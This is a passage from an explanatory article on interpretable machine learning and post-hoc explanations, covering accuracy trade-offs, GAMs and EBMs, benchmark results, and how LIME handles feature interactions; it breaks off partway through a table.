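# Simplicity, accuracy and faithfulness in interpretable and explainable AI

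## What are interpretable models and post-hoc explanations?

Research on interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence studies how people can understand the predictions of machine learning models. Lenders use such models to decide on credit, doctors to estimate risk, and courts to judge how likely a defendant is to offend again. Researchers take two main approaches. Some build interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to read. Others leave a complex model unchanged and produce post-hoc explanations of its behaviour. Both approaches simplify either the model or the description of it, which can leave out something that matters.

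### Models and their accuracy

A model here is a fixed rule that turns a description of a case into a prediction. The description is made up of features, which are separate facts such as a defendant's age, the size of a house or the brightness of one pixel in an image. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) writes a model as a function f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x stands for the features and θ for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the rule. Training sets those numbers from past data. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity and a large neural network are both models, the first with one parameter and the second with millions or billions.

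The accuracy of a classification model is the share of cases it classifies correctly. Training accuracy is measured on the cases the model learned from, and test accuracy is measured on cases the developer held back. Test accuracy is what matters for predicting new cases, because a model can have high training accuracy without being able to predict them. A table that stored every past case with its outcome would have perfect training accuracy, but it could not classify a case it did not contain.

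*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares two decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about a case, on a small standard dataset called Monk 2. CART, an algorithm from 1984, produced a tree with 16 end points, which had a training accuracy of 75.74% and a test accuracy of 69.44%. GOSDT, a newer algorithm, produced a tree with nine end points, which had a training accuracy of 81.07% and a test accuracy of 73.15%. Both trees were less accurate on new cases than on the training data, as models usually are. The smaller tree was more accurate because CART picks its questions one at a time and never revises them, while GOSDT searches for the best balance of accuracy and size. A simple model may therefore predict badly only because it was trained badly.

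### What makes a model interpretable

An interpretable model is small or structured enough for a person to read how it turns features into a prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete example that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. The model predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. A defendant's lawyer could apply these rules by hand.

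It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida, by searching for the list of rules that minimises

fraction of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces training error by at least one percentage point. The choice of λ therefore makes explicit how much training accuracy the developer would give up for a shorter list. Test accuracy may or may not fall as well.

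A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow. Rudin gives two possible reasons, complexity and secrecy, which call for different remedies. COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American courts, draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Publishing a deep neural network would help much less, because even someone who can inspect every parameter would find the computation close to impossible to follow in practice. Gambhir and colleagues compare such a network to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output a person could predict in principle but not in practice.

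The definition of an interpretable model does not specify what a person has to be able to read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated three things that researchers had been conflating, and his terms are still in use.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can use its features and parameters to work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. The three-rule list easily meets this standard. Even this strict definition can be ambiguous for decision trees, because a tree's size grows faster than the number of steps needed to use it. A balanced tree with 4,096 end points takes only twelve yes-or-no questions to reach any one prediction, so a clerk could check every individual decision without understanding the tree as a whole.

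A model is decomposable if each feature, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, is an example. Few people could sum thirty curves in their heads, but a reader can look at the curve for age and see where the predicted risk rises. Lipton warns against taking such readings at face value. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, the weight on vaccination as a predictor of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

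Algorithmic transparency, the last of the three, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a guarantee does little to show whether a person can follow the finished model. For example, a linear model with ten thousand weights has the guarantee but is still hard to follow.

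Researchers still use "interpretable" in several senses. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) benchmarked sixteen interpretable methods and labelled each with the sense that fits it best. They class decision trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable. Explainable Boosting Machines, a type of GAM that learns its curves with many small decision trees, also count as decomposable. Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar stored cases, come under algorithmic transparency. Their procedure is easy to state, but the model is the entire collection of stored cases, which nobody could hold in mind.

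Belonging to a particular family of models therefore doesn't make a model interpretable. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Being small doesn't guarantee interpretability either. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable if it used only a few pixels, and conclude that the right constraints depend on the model's field of application.

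### Explanations made after training

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The method does not change the model, so predictions remain as accurate as before, which is much of the appeal.

*Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes local explanation methods, which explain individual predictions, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour across a dataset. A bank customer who wants to know why the model rejected her application needs a local explanation, while a regulator who wants to know how the model treats debt in general needs a global one.

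Post-hoc explanations also differ in form. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either everywhere or only near a single input. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both produce feature attributions. Other methods pick out similar past cases or write a justification in words. Explanations for images are usually saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most affect the output. A saliency map shows where in the picture the network finds its information, but not how the network uses it. In an example from Rudin, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

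An explanation in this sense describes a model rather than the world. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. It would be correct to explain that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk, but a hospital that took this as medical knowledge would send home the people who most needed care.

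Researchers don't agree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. *GFGE* (2026), a paper that tries to bring explanation methods under one framework, finds three positions in the literature: that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, that explainable models are interpretable but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation, and that the two words mean the same thing. Gambhir and colleagues draw a different distinction, using "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. Despite these disagreements, there is one practical difference between the two approaches, which is that a readable model serves as its own explanation, while a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not match it.

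Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the model's computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. An explanation can have one without the other. A program trained on human-written justifications will produce sentences that sound right but may have nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a risk score.

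A surrogate can match a model in two ways. It can agree with the model's predictions, which many authors call fidelity and which is easy to measure, and it can also reflect how the model arrives at them. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, but not race. Because race correlates with both features in the data, a surrogate that used race could imitate the predictions fairly well, but it would explain them by a feature the model doesn't use. High agreement on predictions is therefore weak evidence about which features a model uses.

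Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation is an approximation and so loses information. They apply the same standard to models that their designers call inherently interpretable. For example, attention weights set how much each word counts in a language model's computation. Many people thought these weights showed the model's reasoning directly, until several studies gave reasons to doubt this.

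### Two separate errors

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the patterns in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Simplicity can reduce either, and much confusion comes from treating these two problems as one.

A developer who insists on a simple model risks losing predictive accuracy, because the data may contain a pattern that no three-rule list can express. Training a complex model and explaining it afterwards keeps the predictions but risks descriptive accuracy, because a short explanation may misdescribe a long computation. Developers can find a poor model by testing it on held-back cases with known outcomes, but to find a poor explanation they have to compare it with the model rather than with the true outcomes.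 An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful to a bad model or misleading about an excellent one.

The conflict between accuracy and interpretability is a paradox only in a loose sense. A strict paradox derives a contradiction from premises that all seem true, whereas here a developer may have to accept less of one aim to get more of the other. Even that conflict is disputed. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz reserve the word "trade-off" for a hard choice between two goods that nobody can have in full together, and they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability require such a choice. They think a proof would be difficult to construct when accuracy is defined narrowly and interpretability only vaguely. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth, while Gambhir and colleagues hold that interpretable models are fundamentally limited in the range of functions they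 can represent. These two claims are less opposed than they sound, since a narrower range reduces accuracy only where the data contain a pattern outside it.

### Two drugs and an interaction

An interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, is an especially easy pattern to lose. *Feature Interaction*, another textbook chapter, illustrates it with a model of house prices. A small house in a bad location costs 150,000. A good location adds 50,000 and a large size adds 100,000. If a large house in a good location costs 300,000, the two effects add up and there is no interaction. If it costs 400,000, the interaction adds a further 100,000, which appears only when the house is both large and in a good location.

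Interactions can do more than enlarge an effect. Suppose equal numbers of patients receive only drug A, only drug B, both drugs, or neither. A patient recovers (output 1) only when taking exactly one of the drugs.

| Drug A | Drug B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| not given | not given | 0 |
| given | not given | 1 |
| not given | given | 1 |
| given | given | 0 |

Adding drug A brings recovery if the patient is not taking drug B, but prevents recovery if the patient is. Whether drug A helps therefore depends on whether the patient is taking drug B, and whether drug B helps depends on drug A in the same way.

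"The patient recovers on exactly one drug" describes the table completely and is simple enough for anyone to understand, remember and apply. A model or explanation cannot express this rule if its form allows only a separate statement about each drug.

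## When do simple models predict worse, and by how much?

A simple model can lose accuracy when its form cannot express a pattern in the data. The size of the loss depends on how strong the pattern is and how much of the outcome is chance. On noisy data with few cases, the simple model may even predict better than a more complex one.

### What additive models cannot express

An additive model of the two-drug table starts from a baseline c, adds an amount α if the patient takes drug A, and adds an amount β if the patient takes drug B:

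prediction = c + α·A + β·B

Here A is 1 if the patient takes drug A and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for drug B. The predictions for "neither drug" and "both drugs" always sum to 2c + α + β, and so do the predictions for "only A" and "only B". In the table, the outcomes for neither and both sum to 0, while those for only A and only B sum to 2, so no choice of c, α and β reproduces the table. The squared error is smallest when c = 0.5 and α and β are both zero, so the best additive model predicts 0.5 for everyone, as does the best model with no features.

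An additive model can be more useful to a doctor who only wants a yes or no. If c is 0, α and β are 1, and the model predicts recovery whenever the total is above 0.5, it is right for three of the four groups and wrong for patients on both drugs. How much worse the model does without the interaction therefore depends on how error is measured.

Adding one term for the pair of drugs solves the problem. The formula A + B − 2AB gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, as in the table.

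A model with pair terms can still miss a pattern that depends on three features together. Suppose there are three drugs, A, B and C, all eight combinations are equally common, and patients recover only if they take an odd number of drugs. Among patients with any given combination of A and B, half also take C, and C decides the outcome, so half of them recover. The same holds for every other pair. No single drug or pair of drugs helps predict recovery, so a model with all the single and pair terms still predicts 0.5 for all eight groups. The rule "an odd number of drugs" is as easy to state as "exactly one drug", but it doesn't fit the form of the model.

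A decision tree can express the two-drug rule with four end points, by splitting patients on A and then on B. For the odd-number rule, the number of end points doubles with every added drug. An algorithm that chooses one split at a time, as CART does, may not find even the small tree, because splitting on A alone leaves a recovery rate of 50% on both branches.

Such perfect reversals are rare in real data. More often, one feature strengthens the effect of another. In the house-price example, a large house in a good location cost 100,000 more than the separate effects of size and location implied. If the four kinds of house are equally common, the best additive model predicts 125,000, 225,000, 275,000 and 375,000. It gets the direction of both effects right, but each prediction is off by 25,000.

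### GAMs and Explainable Boosting Machines

A GAM replaces the fixed amounts α and β with curves. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, write the general form as

g(y) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f<sub>D</sub>(x<sub>D</sub>)

where y is the prediction, f₀ is a constant, and each f<sub>j</sub> is a curve for one of the D features. The function g sets the scale on which the curves add up. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the logarithm of the odds. This choice removes some interactions: if each of two drugs doubles the odds of recovery whatever else the patient takes, their effects add up exactly on that scale. It can't remove a reversal like the one in the drug table, because g never changes which of two predictions is higher.

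Unlike a linear model, a GAM can fit a curve to each variable. For example, the risk that a defendant will reoffend falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that a straight line cannot fit.

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) learns one curve per feature in small steps, starting from a constant prediction. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using a single feature such as age, and adds a little of that tree's output to the model. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all the features many times. The trees for age use no other feature, so their sum is a single stepped curve that a person can plot. The algorithm also repeats the procedure on random resamples of the data and averages the results. EBMs may then add terms for selected pairs of features, each of which a reader can view as a coloured grid. Chang and colleagues left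 pair terms out, so their results show how accurate an EBM can be with only one curve per feature.

### What very sparse models miss

Developers often also want a model to use few features, because five curves are easier to read than fifty. To test how this affects accuracy, Chang and colleagues built a sparse variant of the EBM. The variant grows each new tree on whichever feature reduces the error most, whereas the standard EBM visits the features in turn. Weak features, and features whose information overlaps with a stronger one, therefore get little or no weight.

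On records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, the sparse version's loss, a measure of how far predicted probabilities lie from the outcomes, was only 0.49% higher overall than the other version's. The loss was almost the same for white defendants but 6.48% higher for the 31 Asian defendants. Estimates for groups this small are fragile, and the sparse version did better for the 11 Native American defendants. On a larger income dataset, which gives firmer evidence, the sparse version's loss was 5.27% higher overall, 7.13% higher for 311 people recorded as Indian or Eskimo, and 19.05% higher for 271 people recorded as "other".

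Sparsity penalties make such a result likely. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, each rule in a list built by the algorithm CORELS would have to correct at least 62 of the 6,172 training cases. A rule that applied only to the 31 Asian defendants could not meet that threshold, however accurate it was.

A sparse model can also mislead people who read it to learn about the data. In the Broward County records, the ordinary EBM showed a clear effect of race, while the sparse version showed almost none. Chang and colleagues warn that the sparse model may have captured the same differences through correlated features, where readers wouldn't think to look for them. They don't claim to know which model's curve for race is closer to the true causal effect.

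Smoothness is another form of simplicity, but smooth curves can miss abrupt changes in risk. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, doctors had often not measured blood oxygenation in the healthier ones, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The EBM's curve for mortality risk drops sharply at 332. A GAM built from smooth curves could not represent this drop, so it lowered the curve over a wide range around 332 and underestimated the risk for patients whose measured values fell in that range. The smooth GAM also missed dips in risk that the EBM found at blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which are probably thresholds at which doctors begin more aggressive treatment.

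### When simplicity helps

A more flexible model can fit more real patterns, but it can also fit more chance patterns in its training data. Statisticians usually divide a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict from the features. Bias is the error that remains because the model's form cannot match the true pattern, like the error of 25,000 on each house. Variance is the error that comes from the model's dependence on its particular training sample. Simplifying a model tends to increase bias and reduce variance, and the reduction can be larger than the increase when there are few cases or the outcomes are noisy.

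Four of the ten datasets that Chang and colleagues used show how this balance changes. The figures are AUC in percent on held-back cases. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Random forests average many deep decision trees. Each boosted tree here tests up to three conditions per case, so it can combine three features.

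| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | EBM without pair terms | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 457 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 85.4 |
| Reoffending | 6,172 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 67.4 |
| Pneumonia deaths | 14,199 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 84.5 |
| Intensive-care deaths | 24,508 | 79.3 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 86.0 |

With 457 heart patients, logistic regression, the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, scored highest, but results varied by about six points from one run to the next, so the data don't establish a ranking. On reoffending, the random forest did much worse than every simpler model, as would be expected if it had fitted accidents in the training data. On the intensive-care data, by contrast, accuracy rose with each step in complexity, and the EBM scored 2.6 points below the random forest. The EBM had no terms for combinations of features, so interactions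 are a likely reason for the gap.

Over all ten datasets, the EBM and the boosted trees both averaged an AUC of 86.6. On individual datasets, the EBM ranged from 0.7 points ahead of the better of the two black boxes to 2.6 points behind it.

### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known statement of the view that accuracy and simplicity conflict. In a 2001 essay on two cultures of statistical modelling, he wrote that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called the conflict the Occam dilemma. He had worked on both simple and complex methods, having helped to create CART and then invented random forests. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

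Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman was comparing extremes. She thinks he meant linear models and CART trees when he wrote about simple models. Linear models are too rigid for most problems, and the B that CART got for prediction is weak evidence of how well optimised trees can predict. Computers in 1984 could not have searched for the best whole tree, but current ones can do so in seconds or minutes. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes GAMs and optimised trees.

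Her own experience supported this. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could read the logistic regression model, and their comments helped her team correct the data and restate the problem.

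One project isn't enough to show that this happens in general. Rudin's general argument starts from another observation in Breiman's essay, that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect and used it to criticize statisticians who mistook a well-fitting model for a true account of nature. Rudin uses it to argue against the dilemma Breiman saw between simplicity and accuracy.

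### The Rashomon-set argument

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose loss is close to the lowest that any model in the class achieves:

Rashomon set = all models f in the class with loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε

The developer chooses ε, the difference too small to care about. One argument is that noise fills this set with simple models.

1. Noise in the outcomes makes the measured loss of a model vary more from one sample to another.
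2. Complex models then do worse on new cases than on the training data, and the developer responds by moving to a less complex class of models.
3. Within that class, a larger share of the models perform about equally well, so the Rashomon set is large.
4. A large set has room for whole neighbourhoods of similar models. Around a wavy curve, for instance, lie other curves that differ from it only slightly, and some of them are smoother.
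5. If the simpler class can approximate the more complex one, each such neighbourhood contains at least one simple model. By the definition of the set, that model predicts about as well as the best.

The conclusion depends on two conditions that Rudin states: there must be enough noise to make the set large, and the simple class must approximate the complex one well. The two-drug table can show why neither condition is enough alone.

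Suppose that patients on exactly one drug recover 55% of the time and all others 45% of the time. Outcomes are then mostly random. The full rule has an average squared error of 0.2475, and the additive model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an error of 0.25, which is only 1% higher, so for most purposes the additive model belongs in the Rashomon set. Now suppose the recovery rates are 90% and 10%. Outcomes are still partly random, but the full rule's error falls to 0.09 while the additive model's stays at 0.25, and no other additive model comes near the true pattern.

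Rudin accepts that the argument doesn't apply to problems with little noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair isn't a matter of chance, so there is a right answer for a complex model to find, and very large neural networks dominate work on images and language. She expects the argument to hold where chance affects the outcome, as in medicine or criminal justice. She writes that such networks have made no noticeable progress on many problems in these areas because they are unable to.

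The argument is also weaker than it may sound, because a model in the Rashomon set can be worse than the best model by up to ε. Someone who cares about differences that small may still prefer the best model. The gap between a simple model and the best one on a given dataset has to be measured, because the argument doesn't establish its size.

### Measurements up to 2025

Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues call this strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but note the study covered few interpretable methods apart from GAMs.

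Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a larger comparison run as a permanent public leaderboard for predictions from tables of data. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they reviewed from earlier benchmarks. The rejected datasets included duplicates, artificial data, datasets with fewer than 500 training cases, and datasets for which a random split into training and test cases would be unrealistic. They ran most models with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives. The strongest entries use a weighted average of the predictions from several of these settings.

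The leaderboard reports two main measures. Elo, a rating system from chess, turns pairwise wins into a number. The expected share of datasets on which model 1 beats model 2 is

1 / (1 + 10^((Elo₂ − Elo₁)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000. Elo takes no account of how large each win is.

The other measure, improvability, does. For each dataset it takes the model's error and the lowest error that any entry achieved, and computes

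(error − lowest error) / error

as a percentage. The leaderboard then averages this over datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes the error is 1 − AUC. A model with an AUC of 0.85 has an error of 0.15, and if its gap is 14.4%, the best entry has an error of about 0.128 and an AUC of about 0.872.

The table shows the 2025 results for tuned and ensembled models and the standings at the end of October 2026 from Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*. RealMLP is a neural network, and LightGBM is a widely used form of boosted trees.

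| Model | Elo, 2025 | Average gap, 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Average gap, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1569 | 6.4% | 1476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 8.3% | 1411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% | 1173 | 22.7% |
| Linear | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |

By the 2025 ratings, RealMLP would beat the EBM on 83% of datasets and LightGBM would beat it on 80%. This consistent disadvantage counts against any claim that GAMs generally match the best black boxes. The EBM would beat a linear model on 90% of datasets, and its average gap is less than half the linear model's. These results give good support to Rudin's complaint about linear models. They also support her view that the dilemma is dated, because the EBM now rates higher than the random forest, the black box that Breiman held up as the accurate alternative.

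The gaps are measured against the best entry on each dataset, chosen after the test results were known, so the reference isn't a model anyone could have picked in advance. Even RealMLP, the highest-rated model in 2025, was 6.4% behind this reference.

Erickson and colleagues also trained each EBM eight times on different parts of the training data and averaged the predictions, so the results don't describe a single readable model. The tuned and ensembled entry combines several such groups. An average of GAMs is itself a GAM, with one averaged curve per feature, only if the averaging happens on the scale where the curves add up. Otherwise a reader would have to follow all the models at once. With default settings, and still averaged over eight fits, the EBM had a rating of 1202 and a gap of 16.0%. A single EBM would probably do slightly worse.

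### Tabular foundation models

In 2026 a different kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, moved to the top of the leaderboard. It is a large neural network that its developers train in advance on many tables, most of them artificial. For a new problem, a user gives it the labelled training cases together with the new cases, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

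*TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that a single pass through its network beat every other model on TabArena, including extensively tuned ones. Its successor, *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), followed in September and was overtaken within weeks. At the end of October, Kumo-Tabular led the 99 entries with a rating of 1957 and an average gap of 4.4%. The best EBM was 58th, although many of the entries above it are versions of the same few models. The 703-point difference between their ratings implies that Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets.

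The average gap for EBMs grew from 14.4% to 20.6% because the best result on each dataset improved, not because EBMs got worse. LightGBM's gap roughly doubled for the same reason. Boosted trees, for many years the standard black box for this kind of data, are now much closer in performance to EBMs than to the best models.

These results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's claim that complex networks can't make noticeable progress on noisy problems. Many TabArena datasets involve outcomes that depend heavily on chance, such as credit default, bankruptcy or whether a customer will leave, and neural networks now regularly perform best on them. Rudin may still be right that the advantage on any one noisy dataset is small. When chance accounts for most of the error, no model can remove much of it, and an average over 51 datasets mixes such cases with others in which the features nearly determine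 the outcome.

A developer who chooses an EBM now gives up more accuracy than in 2025, but the more accurate models have also become even harder to understand. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and each of its predictions also depends on the whole training table.

The leading models' advantage on TabArena is less secure under other conditions. BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets, includes tests in which the model has to predict for a later period, or for a hospital or country that was not in the training data. Prior Labs found that conventional neural networks with heavy tuning still did best on those tests and on very large datasets. Linear models were also closer to the leaders on BeyondArena. In Cheng and colleagues' tables for numerical outcomes, the average gap of tuned linear models is 24.5% there, compared with 38.7% on TabArena. The two collections differ in many ways,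 so the change in period or place may not explain the smaller gap. Black boxes still lead on both collections.

### Differences among interpretable models

Choosing a poor interpretable model can reduce accuracy as much as choosing an interpretable model at all. Billa and colleagues tested their sixteen methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They restricted the search to models a person could plausibly read, for example by limiting decision trees to six questions in a row. They included no black boxes, so the study does not measure any accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model over a black box.

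For numerical outcomes, the methods ranked in a clear order, with EBMs and symbolic regression doing best. Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, so it can find a product of two features that an additive model would miss. A neural-network form of GAM and a linear model with added powers and products of the features came next, and plain linear models were near the bottom. Simple properties of a dataset, such as how far it departs from a straight-line relationship, predicted quite reliably which method would do best.

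For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had almost no clear ranking. EBMs had a slight lead, the other methods' results overlapped, and only naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, did poorly on most datasets. The properties of a dataset were not useful for choosing a method.

Part of the difference may come from how accuracy was measured. For numerical outcomes, the researchers scored how close each prediction was to the true value. For yes-or-no outcomes, they used the F1 score, which depends only on which cases fall on the positive side of a threshold. Two models can therefore assign a patient quite different probabilities and still give the same answer. Similarly, the additive model for the two-drug table was worthless by squared error but classified three of the four groups correctly.

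Methods that search explicitly for a small model, such as GOSDT, also needed much more training time than standard methods. Billa and colleagues call this extra time an interpretability tax. It matters less to most organisations than lost accuracy, because they train a model once and use it many times.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the datasets. Chang and colleagues' datasets all have yes-or-no outcomes, and most concern patients, borrowers, defendants or customers. TabArena has many datasets like these, but it also includes physical quantities such as concrete strength, aircraft wing noise and the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Physical laws closely govern these quantities, so there is less noise to hide the effect of a missing interaction. Linear models do very badly on TabArena's 13 datasets with numerical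 outcomes, where they rate 435. The EBM also rates lower on these datasets (1150) than on classification datasets (1302). This pattern fits Rudin's distinction between noisy and noise-free problems better than either side's general claim.

The size of the gap also depends on how much effort goes into the black boxes. In TabArena's first results, the three highest-rated models would all have fallen below the fourth if Erickson and colleagues had tuned them without combining models trained with different settings. A study that runs black boxes with less care will find a smaller gap, but it may still fairly test what an ordinary developer would achieve. The random forest's score of 67.4 on the reoffending data, seven points below the EBM, may reflect its settings as much as its complexity.

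Rankings and averages can give opposite impressions of the same results. If a GAM's AUC were 0.2 points lower than a neural network's on every one of 51 datasets, the network would win every comparison and their Elo ratings would be very far apart. Yet their average AUCs would differ by only 0.2 points, which few hospitals or banks would notice. Percentage gaps can mislead too, because they are relative to the remaining error. A 20% gap means three points of AUC for a model at 85 but only 0.2 points for a model at 99.

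How well a simple model does can even depend on whether it is measured by accuracy or AUC. An additive model can classify three of the four drug groups correctly, but none can reach an AUC above 50% on that table. Its predictions for patients given neither drug and for those given both always have the same sum as its predictions for those given only A and only B, so it can't rank the patients who recover above the rest.

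Finally, the studies address different questions. Kruschel and colleagues say there is no strict trade-off, meaning that a more interpretable model is not always less accurate. A single dataset on which a GAM wins is enough to show that. TabArena measures how often and by how much models lose on average, and a model that loses on average can still win on many datasets. For a particular decision, neither result replaces training a good GAM and a good black box on the same data and comparing them on held-back cases.

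Such a test still doesn't capture how a readable model may help developers find and correct errors in the data. The engineers in New York found mistakes because they could read the model, and a doctor who sees the mortality curve drop at 332 can ask where that number came from. Correcting the data may improve accuracy more than changing the model would, but these benchmarks don't measure any such gain because they give every method the same fixed table.

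## How do LIME and SHAP work, and what do they leave out?

LIME and SHAP both explain single predictions with feature attributions of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ<sub>M</sub>z<sub>M</sub>

Here M is the number of features, and z<sub>i</sub> is 1 if feature i keeps its value from the case being explained and 0 if that value is missing or changed. The attribution for feature i is φ<sub>i</sub>. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods, including LIME, fit this form.

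LIME and SHAP explanations have the same form as the additive model that could not express the two-drug rule. Describing the black box near one case is easier than modeling every case, but the explanation still has no term for an interaction.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any black box. It has five steps:

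1. Divide the case into parts a person can recognise, such as words, patches of an image or columns of a table.
2. Create many variants of the case by changing some of the parts at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each variant.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K features to the model's outputs, and report the coefficients.

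The explanation is the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the variants z, f is the black box, and Ω penalises complexity. In LIME, Ω is infinite for any g with more than K features, so it acts as a strict limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long. LIME instead picks them with the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits those K features again without a penalty. The weight of a variant is

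π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes LIME rely almost entirely on close variants, and a large one makes distant variants count nearly as much.

A short linear explanation can expose a serious error. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation gives readers a reason to distrust the classifier despite its accuracy.

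The same paper describes two limits of LIME. First, the recognisable parts may not capture what the model responds to. For instance, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of image patches can explain that label. Second, the model may be so far from linear, even near the case, that no linear explanation is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variants and showing users the result.

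### LIME on the two-drug table

For a patient who takes both drugs, the model outputs 0, meaning no recovery. Withdrawing either drug alone changes the output to 1, but withdrawing both leaves it at 0.

Suppose LIME samples the four combinations equally often and D² is the number of changed features. Then the kernel gives weight 1 to the original, weight a = exp(−1/σ²) to each variant with one drug withdrawn, and weight a² to the variant with both withdrawn.

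Because the weights multiply, the weighted share of variants without drug B is the same whether or not the patient takes drug A. The coefficient for withdrawing A in an unpenalised fit is therefore the weighted average of its effect with B and its effect without B. Variants with B carry 1/(1+a) of the weight, and there withdrawing A raises the output by 1. Variants without B carry a/(1+a) of the weight, and there withdrawing A lowers it by 1. So

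coefficient = 1/(1+a) − a/(1+a) = (1−a)/(1+a)

The coefficient for withdrawing B is the same. The table shows the result for three values of a, and the linear model's prediction for a patient on neither drug, for whom the true output is 0. The last column is R², the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for.

| a | Coefficient for withdrawing each drug | Prediction for neither drug | R² |
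|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.65 | 0.80 |
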